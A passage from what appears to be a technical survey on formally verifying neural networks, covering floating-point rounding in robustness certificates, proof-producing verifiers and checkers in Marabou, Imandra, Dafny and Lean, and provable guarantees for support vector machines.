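A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant that is valid at every distance. Murray keeps the constant of the exact function and separately bounds the gap between exact and computed values. For layer k, let rₖ bound the size of the exact values and Dₖ the accumulated rounding error, both for every input within ε of x. In a ReLU network, leaving out much smaller terms,

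r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε,  rₖ = ‖Wₖ‖·rₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖

D₀ = 0,  Dₖ = ‖Wₖ‖·Dₖ₋₁ + (γₙ + u)·‖|Wₖ|‖·rₖ₋₁ + u·‖bₖ‖

Here |Wₖ| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Each layer scales the errors it receives and adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles.

These formulas are valid only if nothing overflows. Before calculating Dₖ, the certifier therefore checks for each unit, with weights w and bias b, that

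(1 + γₙ)·‖w‖·(rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁) + |b|

is below the largest number in the format, again leaving out a tiny term. It also checks the largest single product. This is not circular, because the check for one layer only needs the error bound from the layer before.

At the last layer, these bounds limit the error in the margin to E₁ at x and E₂ at any input within ε of x. Three inequalities then give Murray's condition, m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0. The computed margin at a nearby input is at least the exact margin there minus E₂. The exact margin there is at least the exact margin at x minus L·ε. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin m minus E₁.

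All of this requires an upper bound on the norm of each weight matrix, and the certifier must not round that bound down. Because ‖MᵀM‖ = ‖M‖², the method multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, repeats this with the result, takes a crude upper bound on the norm of the last matrix, and undoes the squaring with square roots. After 12 rounds, even if the crude bound is 16 times too large, the resulting bound on the norm of M is less than 0.1% too large. Computing the bounds in exact fractions took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the multiplications in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on their rounding error, which takes 19.5 seconds.

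The table shows the share of test examples that Murray's certifier can certify for six networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier ignores rounding in the network for the third column and accounts for it in the fourth. For the last column, it also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the difference between the two runs at x and the actual size of the hidden values, instead of relying on the worst case.

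| Data set | ε | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

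Rounding has little effect except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large relative to ε, the distance to be certified. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the margin a certificate needs in exact arithmetic grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 200 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for the 62-character network. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-character network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

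The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing for the three sabotaged networks at the standard distances. In 16-bit arithmetic it certifies nothing. Unlike the theorems, the certifier has no machine-checked proof, since it is an ordinary Python program.

Murray also compared this certifier with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich that bounds each unit between linear functions and adds rounding errors to these bounds. On CIFAR-10, ERAN could verify 41.3% of the test images as correctly classified and robust when it ignored 32-bit rounding, but only 3.0% when it included most of it. Murray's certifier went from 36.0% to 27.5% with measurements, and took milliseconds per image on a laptop. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding in every product, and these allowances multiply through the layers. The comparison favors Murray's method in that all these networks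 were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, though ERAN had the advantage of covering a smaller set of changes to each image.

### Encoding every rounded operation

A verifier that relies on error bounds can reject properties that are true. In principle, it can avoid this by reasoning about the exact rounded result of every operation. Software verification tools already do this for C programs, and several of them translate each operation into logical formulas about individual bits.

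*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs. Each program contains a piece of neural network code and a condition, and the tool has to determine whether any input violates that condition. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. In one program, the condition is that the 32-bit version of SoftSign never decreases, and some inputs violate it.

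On average, each tool answered about 100 problems correctly (11%) and 27 incorrectly (3%), and reached no verdict on the rest. More than a fifth of the answers were therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They also did not fully support C's mathematical library, but supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh made almost no difference. Earlier research had found that such tools could not prove two matrix multiplication programs equivalent for sizes above about 10 × 10 × 10.

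An earlier version of the benchmark gave the tools' developers problems to practice on, which led to large gains for most tools between 2023 and 2024. The new version was added to the annual software verification competition in its 2026 edition, but its effect has been smaller so far.

A mixed-integer program can also take rounding into account. Instead of requiring a unit's value h to equal w·x exactly, we allow

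w·x − e ≤ h ≤ w·x + e

where e is a bound on the rounding error. The solver then has to rule out violations for every value in this band. This is sound if the solver's own rounding is under control, but it can produce counterexamples that no real rounding would cause. A 2024 tool called FMIPVerify combines mixed-integer programming with intervals for the rounded values. Murray notes that its developers evaluated it only on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and on networks about a tenth the size of his.

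### Why a finite set of inputs can be harder

Many deployed networks are quantized, meaning they use small integers instead of floating-point numbers. The sum of a thousand products of 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most about 16 million, which a 32-bit integer can hold exactly, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Rounding occurs only when the program scales the sum back to 8 bits.

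There are also only finitely many inputs, but this does not make the proof easier. Consider an image of 101 pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), and a network that computes

s = 2(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₁) − 101,  y = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s)

The specification is y ≥ 1. It is true for every black-and-white image, because s is an even number minus an odd one and so is never zero. If pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, the specification is false and easy to refute, since s is zero when every pixel is ½.

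The true version is hard to prove with a verifier that doesn't use the properties of odd and even numbers. Suppose the verifier splits the problem into cases by setting some pixels to 0 or 1 and letting the others vary continuously. If it sets 50 pixels or fewer, the rest can still take fractional values that make s zero. Every case must therefore set at least 51 pixels, which requires at least 2⁵¹ cases, or about two million billion. When inputs vary continuously, those that share an activation pattern form one solid region, which a linear program can search quickly. This method no longer works if only separate points in the region are allowed. The tiny steps that rounding creates inside a network have the same effect.

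In 2021 Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists expect it to be larger. Their result allows specifications about individual bits and treats the number of bits per value as part of the problem, so a one-line problem can involve numbers with a million bits. For a fixed format, such as 8-bit integers or 32-bit floating-point numbers, a counterexample is short and we can check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore doesn't show that rounding takes verification outside NP on actual hardware. Verification is still difficult in practice because nobody has found exact bounds for rounded networks that can be computed quickly.

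### What rounded networks can represent

In 2025 Geonho Hwang and colleagues proved that rounding does not, at least in principle, prevent a network from being provably robust. They showed that for any target function, there is a floating-point network that returns the correctly rounded value of that function on every input in its range. For any box of inputs to this network, interval propagation, the simplest kind of verifier, returns the smallest interval that contains all the outputs. If the target is a robust classifier, interval propagation can therefore prove that the network is robust too. For networks of real numbers, the corresponding theorem guarantees only an approximation, although it can be as close as we like.

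The theorem's conditions are mild. It assumes a fixed order of operations and covers common activation functions. It also covers networks with no activation function, which could compute only linear functions in exact arithmetic, because rounding makes them nonlinear. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 8,388,608 (2²³) are 1 apart, so adding 8,388,608 to a number between 0 and 1 and then subtracting it rounds the number to 0 or 1. The theorem shows only that suitable networks exist, not that they are small or that training would find them.

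### A prize for one bit

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argued that conclusions about networks are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. In the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's question session, Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools and works at Anthropic, had offered $1,000 for a proof about EfficientNet, a standard family of image classifiers. The proof had to establish, before 2023, the largest possible change in any class's probability when only the lowest bit of one pixel changes. Contestants could choose the weights, but the network had to classify at least 99% of MNIST digits correctly, and the proof could not involve running it. He also offered to bet that nobody would produce such a proof by 2025, or prove anything similar about a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

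Maxwell, another participant, proposed weights that turn every pixel into exactly 0 or 1. The first layer multiplies each pixel by 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format. The next step, batch normalization, ordinarily rescales the values to a convenient range. Here it would divide by 2⁻⁴⁹ and multiply by 2¹⁰⁰. If the program first divides the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255, the arithmetic works:

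| Step | Pixel value 127 | Pixel value 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 255 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| Multiply by 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 0 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ |
| Divide by 2⁻⁴⁹ | 0 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Multiply by 2¹⁰⁰ | 0 | 1 |

The format has no number between 0 and 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so rounding to nearest turns 0.498 × 2⁻¹⁴⁹ into 0 and 0.502 × 2⁻¹⁴⁹ into 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Changing the lowest bit turns 126 into 127 or 128 into 129, or the reverse, but never moves a pixel between 127 and 128. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input, and the largest possible change in its output is zero. Maxwell expected the network to reach 99% accuracy on black-and-white digits, which is plausible for a data set this simple, but he had not trained one.

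The proof depends on details of the software. If the pixels enter as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the first multiplication is exact and no pixel becomes black or white. Batch normalization also adds a small constant before taking the square root it divides by. With PyTorch's default setting, the divisor cannot be smaller than about 0.003, which rules out 2⁻⁴⁹. This limit is easy to work around because each pixel still has only two possible values, and later layers can enlarge the difference between them.

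A more serious problem is that deployment software often merges batch normalization into the weights of the layer before it. Maxwell's three factors multiply to exactly 1, so after merging, each pixel passes through unchanged and its lowest bit can matter again. The exact function also leaves each pixel unchanged, so his proof holds for one particular floating-point program but not for the real-valued network it implements.

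Hardware or software that flushes tiny numbers to zero also defeats the proposal. To save time, it replaces every nonzero 32-bit result smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ in size with 0. Murray found that the machine learning library TensorFlow does this in 32-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to turn it off. Maxwell's first layer would then output 0 for every pixel of every image. The lowest bit would still have no effect, but the network would give the same answer for every digit and be right about 11% of the time at best.

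Murray's error bounds are far less fragile. To cover flushing, he raises the allowance for underflow from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁶ per operation and applies it to additions as well. The resulting bounds hold with or without flushing, and since 2⁻¹²⁶ is about 10⁻³⁸, the larger allowance hardly affects a certificate. He has not machine-checked this extension.

Hatfield-Dodds accepted Maxwell's assumptions as fair and said he would gladly pay if the idea worked, though he thought it had little resemblance to a useful safety proof. Maxwell said he would write the code when he had time. His public profile lists no later comment about it, and neither of them seems to have announced a payment.

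### Whether floating-point numbers matter

Another commenter thought the challenge was easy because image classifiers have Lipschitz constants, so one can ignore the activation functions and calculate a bound from the weight matrices. The commenter doubted that floating-point numbers mattered much, especially for a loose bound. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this was the crux of their disagreement, because problems with precision, underflow and overflow occur in practice. He offered half the prize for any non-trivial bound.

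For 32-bit arithmetic and ordinary weights, Murray's results mostly support the commenter. Rounding adds a term to the bound, but this term makes little difference on five of his six networks. However, a bound on a change in probability is trivial unless it is below 1, and EfficientNet has dozens of layers whose norms multiply, which could push the bound above 1. EfficientNet also uses smooth activation functions, batch normalization and connections that skip layers. Murray's theorem doesn't cover the rounding these introduce, although he expects that each would only add another term.

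A different choice of weights shows where floating-point numbers do matter. In exact arithmetic, we could win half the prize by multiplying the scores of a trained EfficientNet by a tiny positive number, which keeps their order and therefore the accuracy. Even a crude bound on the scores is enough, because we can make the multiplier so small that all ten probabilities stay close to 10% for every image, and no change to a pixel can move them far. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, eᵗ rounds to exactly 1 when t is smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the crude bound is billions of times larger than the scores on real images, the required multiplier makes all ten computed probabilities equal, so they no longer distinguish the digits. In floating-point arithmetic, the proof therefore needs a reasonably tight bound on the scores, and finding one is the difficult part of the original problem.

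The same disagreement arose in a 2024 online discussion about large language models. One participant argued that unpredictable hardware is no obstacle, because a proof only needs to enclose every possible result. Another replied that for a model such as Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, running in 8-bit floating point, the intervals would become far too wide to be useful. Both points are correct. In a common 8-bit format with four significant binary digits, u is 1/16, so γₙ is undefined for sums of 16 or more terms if the additions also use that format. Adding in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this failure, but the program still rounds the numbers it multiplies to 8 bits, and a sound proof has to carry those errors through every layer.

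## Checking the verifier: certificates and proof assistants

A verifier can give wrong results even when the method it implements is sound in theory. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both use sound methods, yet Tsao and Talbot found that each reported false properties as proved. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but running the network can't confirm a report that no counterexample exists.

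Proving a modern verifier correct is difficult because it is a large program tuned for speed. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) estimates that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Some researchers instead make the verifier produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. Others replace the verifier with a certifier simple enough to be proved correct.

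### Farkas' lemma

Suppose a verifier reports that no numbers x and y satisfy both of these inequalities:

x + 2y ≤ 3

−2x − 4y ≤ −8

If we multiply the first inequality by 2 and add the second, the left-hand sides cancel and we get 0 ≤ −2, which is false, so no solution exists. The multipliers 2 and 1 are a complete proof, and we can check it without knowing how the verifier found them.

For a longer list of inequalities, written Ax ≤ b, the certificate is a vector λ with one multiplier per inequality. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the three conditions that a checker has to test:

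λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = 0,  λᵀb < 0

If some x satisfied every inequality, then 0 = λᵀAx ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. The checker's soundness depends only on this argument. Farkas' lemma adds that whenever the inequalities have no solution, such a vector λ exists, so there is a certificate for the verifier to find.

### A tree of cases

A ReLU network isn't linear, so its certificate also has to record case splits. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, work through a network with two ReLU units:

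h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = ReLU(−2h)

The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The specification is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. To prove it, we assume that a counterexample exists and derive a contradiction in each case:

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ −2, x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −1 |
| First unit on, second off | y ≤ 0, −y ≤ −0.25 | 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |
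| Both units on | 2x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ −2, x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 ≤ −2 |

These cases form a tree. The root is the original problem, each branching point records the ReLU unit on which the verifier split, and each leaf holds a vector of multipliers. Starting from the root, the checker confirms at each branching point that the two branches are the "on" and "off" states of a ReLU unit in the network, and it adds the matching inequalities. At each leaf, it tests the multipliers. A counterexample would have to satisfy all the inequalities at some leaf, so none exists if every leaf passes.

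A counterexample is always short, but a proof tree can have exponentially many leaves. If every true property had a certificate of polynomial size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Certificates from Marabou

In 2022 Isac and colleagues built certificates of this kind into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce them. The simplex method adds multiples of equations to one another, so Marabou only needs to record which multiples it used. For each variable it stores one vector that justifies the current lower bound and one that justifies the upper bound. It overwrites a vector when it finds a better bound, so memory use doesn't grow as it derives thousands of bounds.

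Some deductions are not sums of equations. For example, ReLU(z) is never less than z, so if a unit's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The certificate stores such a step as a lemma containing the known bound and the new bound. The lemma also includes a vector that proves the known bound, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. The checker needs a separate rule for each kind of lemma.

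Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou proved 113 of the 180, and producing the certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 certificates. The other 97 certificates passed completely. Isac and colleagues then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that calculates more reliably but is far too slow to verify whole networks. It confirmed every one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, although parts of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding.

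The certificates did not cover everything Marabou does. Isac and colleagues turned off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, and Marabou's preprocessing ran before proof recording began. The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, so rounding errors could in principle make it accept an invalid proof.

### A checker with a proof

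In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced the C++ checker with one they proved sound, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they run the same program they proved correct. The checker calculates with exact numbers of unlimited length. Soundness here means that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at the tree's root. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), team member Ekaterina Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

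Desmartin and colleagues tested their Imandra checker on a network with 137 ReLU units that predicts vehicle collisions and on a robot controller with 32. It accepted all 456 certificates, each smaller than 5 megabytes. On average, Marabou took about 5.5 seconds to find a proof and Imandra took about 25 seconds to check it. The C++ checker took at most a few hundredths of a second. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that most of the difference comes from the exact arithmetic and from data structures chosen to make proofs easier.

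These networks are smaller than those of ACAS Xu, and scaling up will require the lemmas about ReLU units. The Imandra checker can process such lemmas, but its soundness proof doesn't cover them yet, so the team turned them off for the tests. The theorem also starts from Marabou's own translation of the network into equations and bounds, including bounds that Marabou calculates in advance for the hidden units. If a bug made one of these bounds too narrow, the checker would accept it as part of the problem.

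### A certifier with a proof

Tobler and colleagues instead verified a program that uses Lipschitz bounds to certify robustness directly. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each procedure must do and an automatic prover checks that the code does it.

They had good reason to distrust unverified code. Their program builds on a published certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, in which they found three faults:

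- To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by that length. When a layer's weights were small, this made the Lipschitz constant too small.
- When two classes tied for the highest score, it ignored the tied rival. It could therefore certify an input that lay exactly on the boundary between two classes, at any distance.
- For weights of about 10⁻³⁸, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0, so every answer appeared robust.

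Tobler and colleagues exploited the first fault by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer in a digit classifier and doubling those of the next, which leaves the exact function unchanged. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The old method for estimating norms is also unsound by design, because it approaches the true value from below.

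The new program has two stages. The first calculates upper bounds on how fast the difference between any two scores can change, and the proof shows that these bounds are never too small. The second, a single loop of about a dozen lines, compares the bounds with the scores for a particular input. Its theorem states that if the loop returns "true" and the bounds are valid, the network gives the same answer for every input within ε of that one. The proofs take a few textbook facts about matrices as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

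The verified program certified almost as many test images as the unverified one:

| Data set | Hidden neurons | Time for first stage | Certified | Certified by old program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.76% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 83.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 46.42% |

The first stage runs once per network. After that, certifying each answer takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and these networks had to be trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small. On CIFAR-10, the network classified only 57.7% of the images correctly.

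The theorem assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, which is why Murray could later find false certificates. His newer certifier accounts for the network's rounding, but its code is unverified. Neither certifier therefore has both verified code and a theorem that covers the network's rounding.

### Networks inside proof assistants

A proof assistant can also define neural networks as mathematical objects, so that people can prove theorems about them directly. Many of these theorems cover a whole class of networks and so require no trained weights. In 2025, for instance, Matteo Cipollina, Michail Karatarakis and Freek Wiedijk used the proof assistant Lean to formalize Hopfield networks, whose units repeatedly update one another. The classic argument that these networks settle into a stable state uses an "energy" that never increases.

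Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, give two definitions of a feedforward network in the proof assistant Isabelle. One describes a network as a graph of neurons, as textbooks do, and the other as a sequence of layers, as machine learning software does. They prove that the two definitions agree on networks that both can represent. They also wrote a tool that imports trained networks from TensorFlow.js, a machine learning library for web browsers, and used it to prove safety and correctness properties of small examples, such as a network that classifies lines on a grid. The imported weights become real numbers in Isabelle, so the proofs are about networks computed in real arithmetic.

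*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) represents a neural network in Lean as a graph of basic operations. Lean can interpret the same graph with real numbers, intervals or a bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The team, which includes Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang of α,β-CROWN, proved that interval propagation is sound for the supported operations. They also proved that backpropagation, which training programs use to work out how to adjust each weight, computes the correct derivatives in real arithmetic.

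George and colleagues report more modest results on trained networks. One network classifies 8-by-8-pixel digits with a single linear layer. It was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and a checker written in Lean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per input. On 30 problems about fully connected MNIST networks, interval propagation in Lean proved none and CROWN proved six. An external program running α-CROWN reported 13 as proved, but they count such results only once Lean has replayed the calculation. The replay can reuse the slopes that the external program found, so Lean doesn't have to search for them again.

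George and colleagues describe the six MNIST results as verified by Lean, but the results depend on a program written in Lean and on its rounding errors being harmless, not on a theorem that Lean's kernel has checked for each network. The kernel is the small core that checks every proof. To save time, the program replays the bounds using the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which the kernel could not reason about when the paper was written. The bit-by-bit model avoids this problem, but one step in designing a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python. Newer versions of Lean may help, since *FloatLib* (2026), a library for verified floating-point arithmetic, refers to logical models of floating-point numbers in Lean 4.34.0.

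### What people still have to trust

Once a proof assistant has checked a proof, nobody has to read it line by line. People still have to check that the definitions, axioms and final statement express what they intended. Murray developed his Rocq proofs with the AI systems Claude Code and ChatGPT, and these are the parts that he audited himself. A guarantee about a deployed network also depends on several things outside the proof:

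- The file that the verifier reads has to describe the network that will run. George and colleagues warn that some export tools record only the operations used in one particular run, so they can miss a branch that the program takes on other inputs. Even the weights can change slightly. In an example from Brucker and Stell, the import tool writes one weight as −4.7318925857543945, while the 32-bit number in the file is exactly −4.73189258575439453125. This difference is harmless in practice, but the theorem is then about a slightly different network.
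- The specification has to match how people use the network. A proof for pixel values between 0 and 1 is no help if the deployed program supplies values between 0 and 255.
- Compilers have to preserve what was proved. Dafny checks the source code of a certifier, but a compiler then translates it into the program that runs. The network usually passes through a compiler too, which may merge or reorder its operations, and merging two layers was enough to defeat Maxwell's proof about the lowest bit of a pixel.
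- The hardware has to follow the arithmetic rules that the proof assumes. TorchLean can run networks on a GPU, but the GPU programs are outside Lean's kernel. Where George and colleagues have only tested that such a program agrees with its formal definition, they list the agreement as an assumption.

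## What is proved about support vector machines

Support vector machines are a fair comparison for neural networks. A linear one that distinguishes two handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 weights, and no single weight means anything to a reader. Mathematicians can still prove much about the classifier because its weights solve a simple geometric problem.

### The widest gap

Each training example is a vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b and answers with its sign. Inputs with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. The hard-margin support vector machine solves

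minimize ½‖w‖²  subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

The distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so the constraints keep every training example at least 1/‖w‖ away. The distance 1/‖w‖ is the margin, and minimizing ‖w‖ maximizes it.

Suppose the training set is (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. The constraints are w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₂ − b ≥ 1. Together they imply w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies this is w = (½, ½), and b then has to be 0. Since ‖w‖ = 1/√2, the margin is √2.

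If no hyperplane separates the two classes, the hard-margin problem has no solution. The soft-margin version lets each example fall short by some amount ξᵢ, at a price C per unit:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ  subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Both problems have a second form, the dual, with one multiplier αᵢ for each training example:

maximize Σαᵢ − ½‖Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ‖²  subject to  αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σαᵢyᵢ = 0

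The soft-margin dual also requires αᵢ ≤ C. The best weights are w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ. In the example both multipliers are ¼, which again gives w = (½, ½). The support vectors are the examples with positive multipliers. If we add a third example, (3, 2) with label +1, its score is 2.5, above the required 1, so its multiplier is 0 and the solution stays the same.

The dual uses the training inputs only through dot products. We can therefore replace each dot product with a kernel k(x, z), a function that equals the dot product of two longer vectors φ(x) and φ(z). The score becomes Σαᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b. For example, (x·z)² is the dot product of (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with the corresponding vector for z. No straight line separates the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), labeled +1, from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), labeled −1. With the kernel (x·z)², setting every multiplier to ⅛ solves the dual, and the score simplifies to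 x₁x₂, which has the correct sign at all four points. The Gaussian kernel, e^(−s‖x − z‖²) for some s > 0, corresponds to vectors φ(x) with infinitely many entries, which the program never has to calculate.

Theorems about support vector machines differ in what they describe and what they assume:

| Theorem | Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training can reach the best weights, and anyone can check that it did | One training run | None about the source of the data |
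| A large margin limits the error on new data | The algorithm, or every classifier with that margin | Independent examples from one source |
| The expected error is at most the expected share of support vectors | The algorithm, averaged over training sets | Independent examples from one source |
| A formula gives the exact distance within which the answer cannot change | One trained classifier at one input | A linear score |

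### Checking a training run

Both training problems are convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Training a deep network is not a convex problem.

The dual also lets us check the result without trusting the program that found it. Take any w and b that satisfy the hard-margin constraints and any α that satisfies the dual's, and let v = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ. Then

½‖w‖² ≥ ½‖w‖² − Σαᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1] = ½‖w‖² − w·v + Σαᵢ ≥ Σαᵢ − ½‖v‖²

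The first step subtracts only terms that are zero or positive. In the second step, b drops out because Σαᵢyᵢ = 0. The last step holds because ½‖w − v‖² is never negative. Any permitted α therefore gives a lower bound on ½‖w‖² for all possible weights. In the two-point example, the lower bound and the value of ½‖w‖² at w = (½, ½) both equal ¼, which proves that (½, ½) is optimal. The multipliers serve as a proof certificate, much like those in Farkas' lemma.

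A real training program rounds, so the primal and dual objective values differ slightly. Because the problem is convex, ½‖w − w*‖² is at most this difference, where w* is the optimal weight vector. Suppose the program returns w = (0.51, 0.51), b = 0 and multipliers of 0.24. The primal value is 0.2601 and the dual value is 0.2496, so they differ by 0.0105 and w lies within 0.145 of the optimum. The true distance is 0.014. A checker that uses exact fractions can prove such a bound for the floating-point weights actually stored.

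### Support vectors and the error on new data

A support vector machine with optimal weights can still classify new examples badly. The theorems that bound this error assume that training and new examples come independently from the same source. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) object that nobody can verify this assumption, even in principle.

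The simplest bound comes from leaving out one training example, training on the rest and testing the classifier on the omitted example. We repeat this for every example and count the errors. Leaving out an example that is not a support vector doesn't change the solution, so the classifier still gets that example right. The number of errors is therefore at most the number of support vectors. Averaged over training sets, the share of errors in this procedure equals the expected error of a machine trained on one example fewer, which gives

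expected error ≤ (expected number of support vectors) / (number of training examples)

Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, finds this bound in the 1995 paper by Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik that introduced the soft margin. If training sets of 1,000 examples produce 50 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most 5%. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so it also holds for the Gaussian kernel. In the two-point example, both points are support vectors and the bound is 100%. The leave-one-out procedure misclassifies both, because a machine trained on one point assigns every input to that point's class.

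The theorem is about averages, so one training run with 50 support vectors does not prove that the resulting classifier has an error of at most 5%. *Model Selection for Support Vector Machine Classification* cautions that the result about the average gives no information about the variance of the leave-one-out estimate.

### Margins and the error on new data

Raginsky and Recht also bound the leave-one-out error through the margin, at first without any probability. They consider hard-margin machines with b = 0. When we leave out example i, the new classifier's score for it may fall short of the required 1. They prove that this shortfall is at most ‖xᵢ‖²αᵢ, where αᵢ is the example's multiplier in the full training set. The multipliers add up to ‖w‖². If no input is longer than R and the margin is ρ = 1/‖w‖, the average shortfall over n examples is therefore at most

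R²‖w‖²/n = R²/(ρ²n)

Every wrong answer has a shortfall of at least 1, so the same number bounds the share of errors. This holds for every data set that such a machine can separate, even one that an adversary chose.

Only the guarantee for new data involves probability. If n examples come independently from a source that some hyperplane separates with margin ρ, the expected error is at most R²/(ρ²n). With R = 1, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1%, regardless of the dimension. Raginsky and Recht credit the result to Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who proved it in 1974.

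A user who trains only once wants a bound that holds for nearly every training set. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a hard-margin machine is at most

c·[R²/(ρ²n) + log(1/δ)/n]

where ρ is the margin on the training set and c is a fixed constant. No learning algorithm can have a better guarantee of this kind, apart from the value of c. They don't give that value, so the formula shows how the error shrinks but does not yield a percentage. When the margin is tiny, a bound based on the dimension d can be better. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, replaced R²/ρ² with d, which settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had raised in 1974.

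These results depend on the support vector machine having chosen the hyperplane. Other theorems cover every hyperplane at once, however someone found it. For R = 1 and training examples that all lie beyond the margin, the bound that Larsen and Schalburg (2025) prove in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* is

c·[ln(eρ²n)/(ρ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n]

The extra logarithm is unavoidable in a bound based on the margin alone. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) constructs data sources for which some hyperplane with the required margin is likely to have an error large enough to require the logarithm. A support vector machine therefore has a slightly stronger guarantee than its margin alone would justify.

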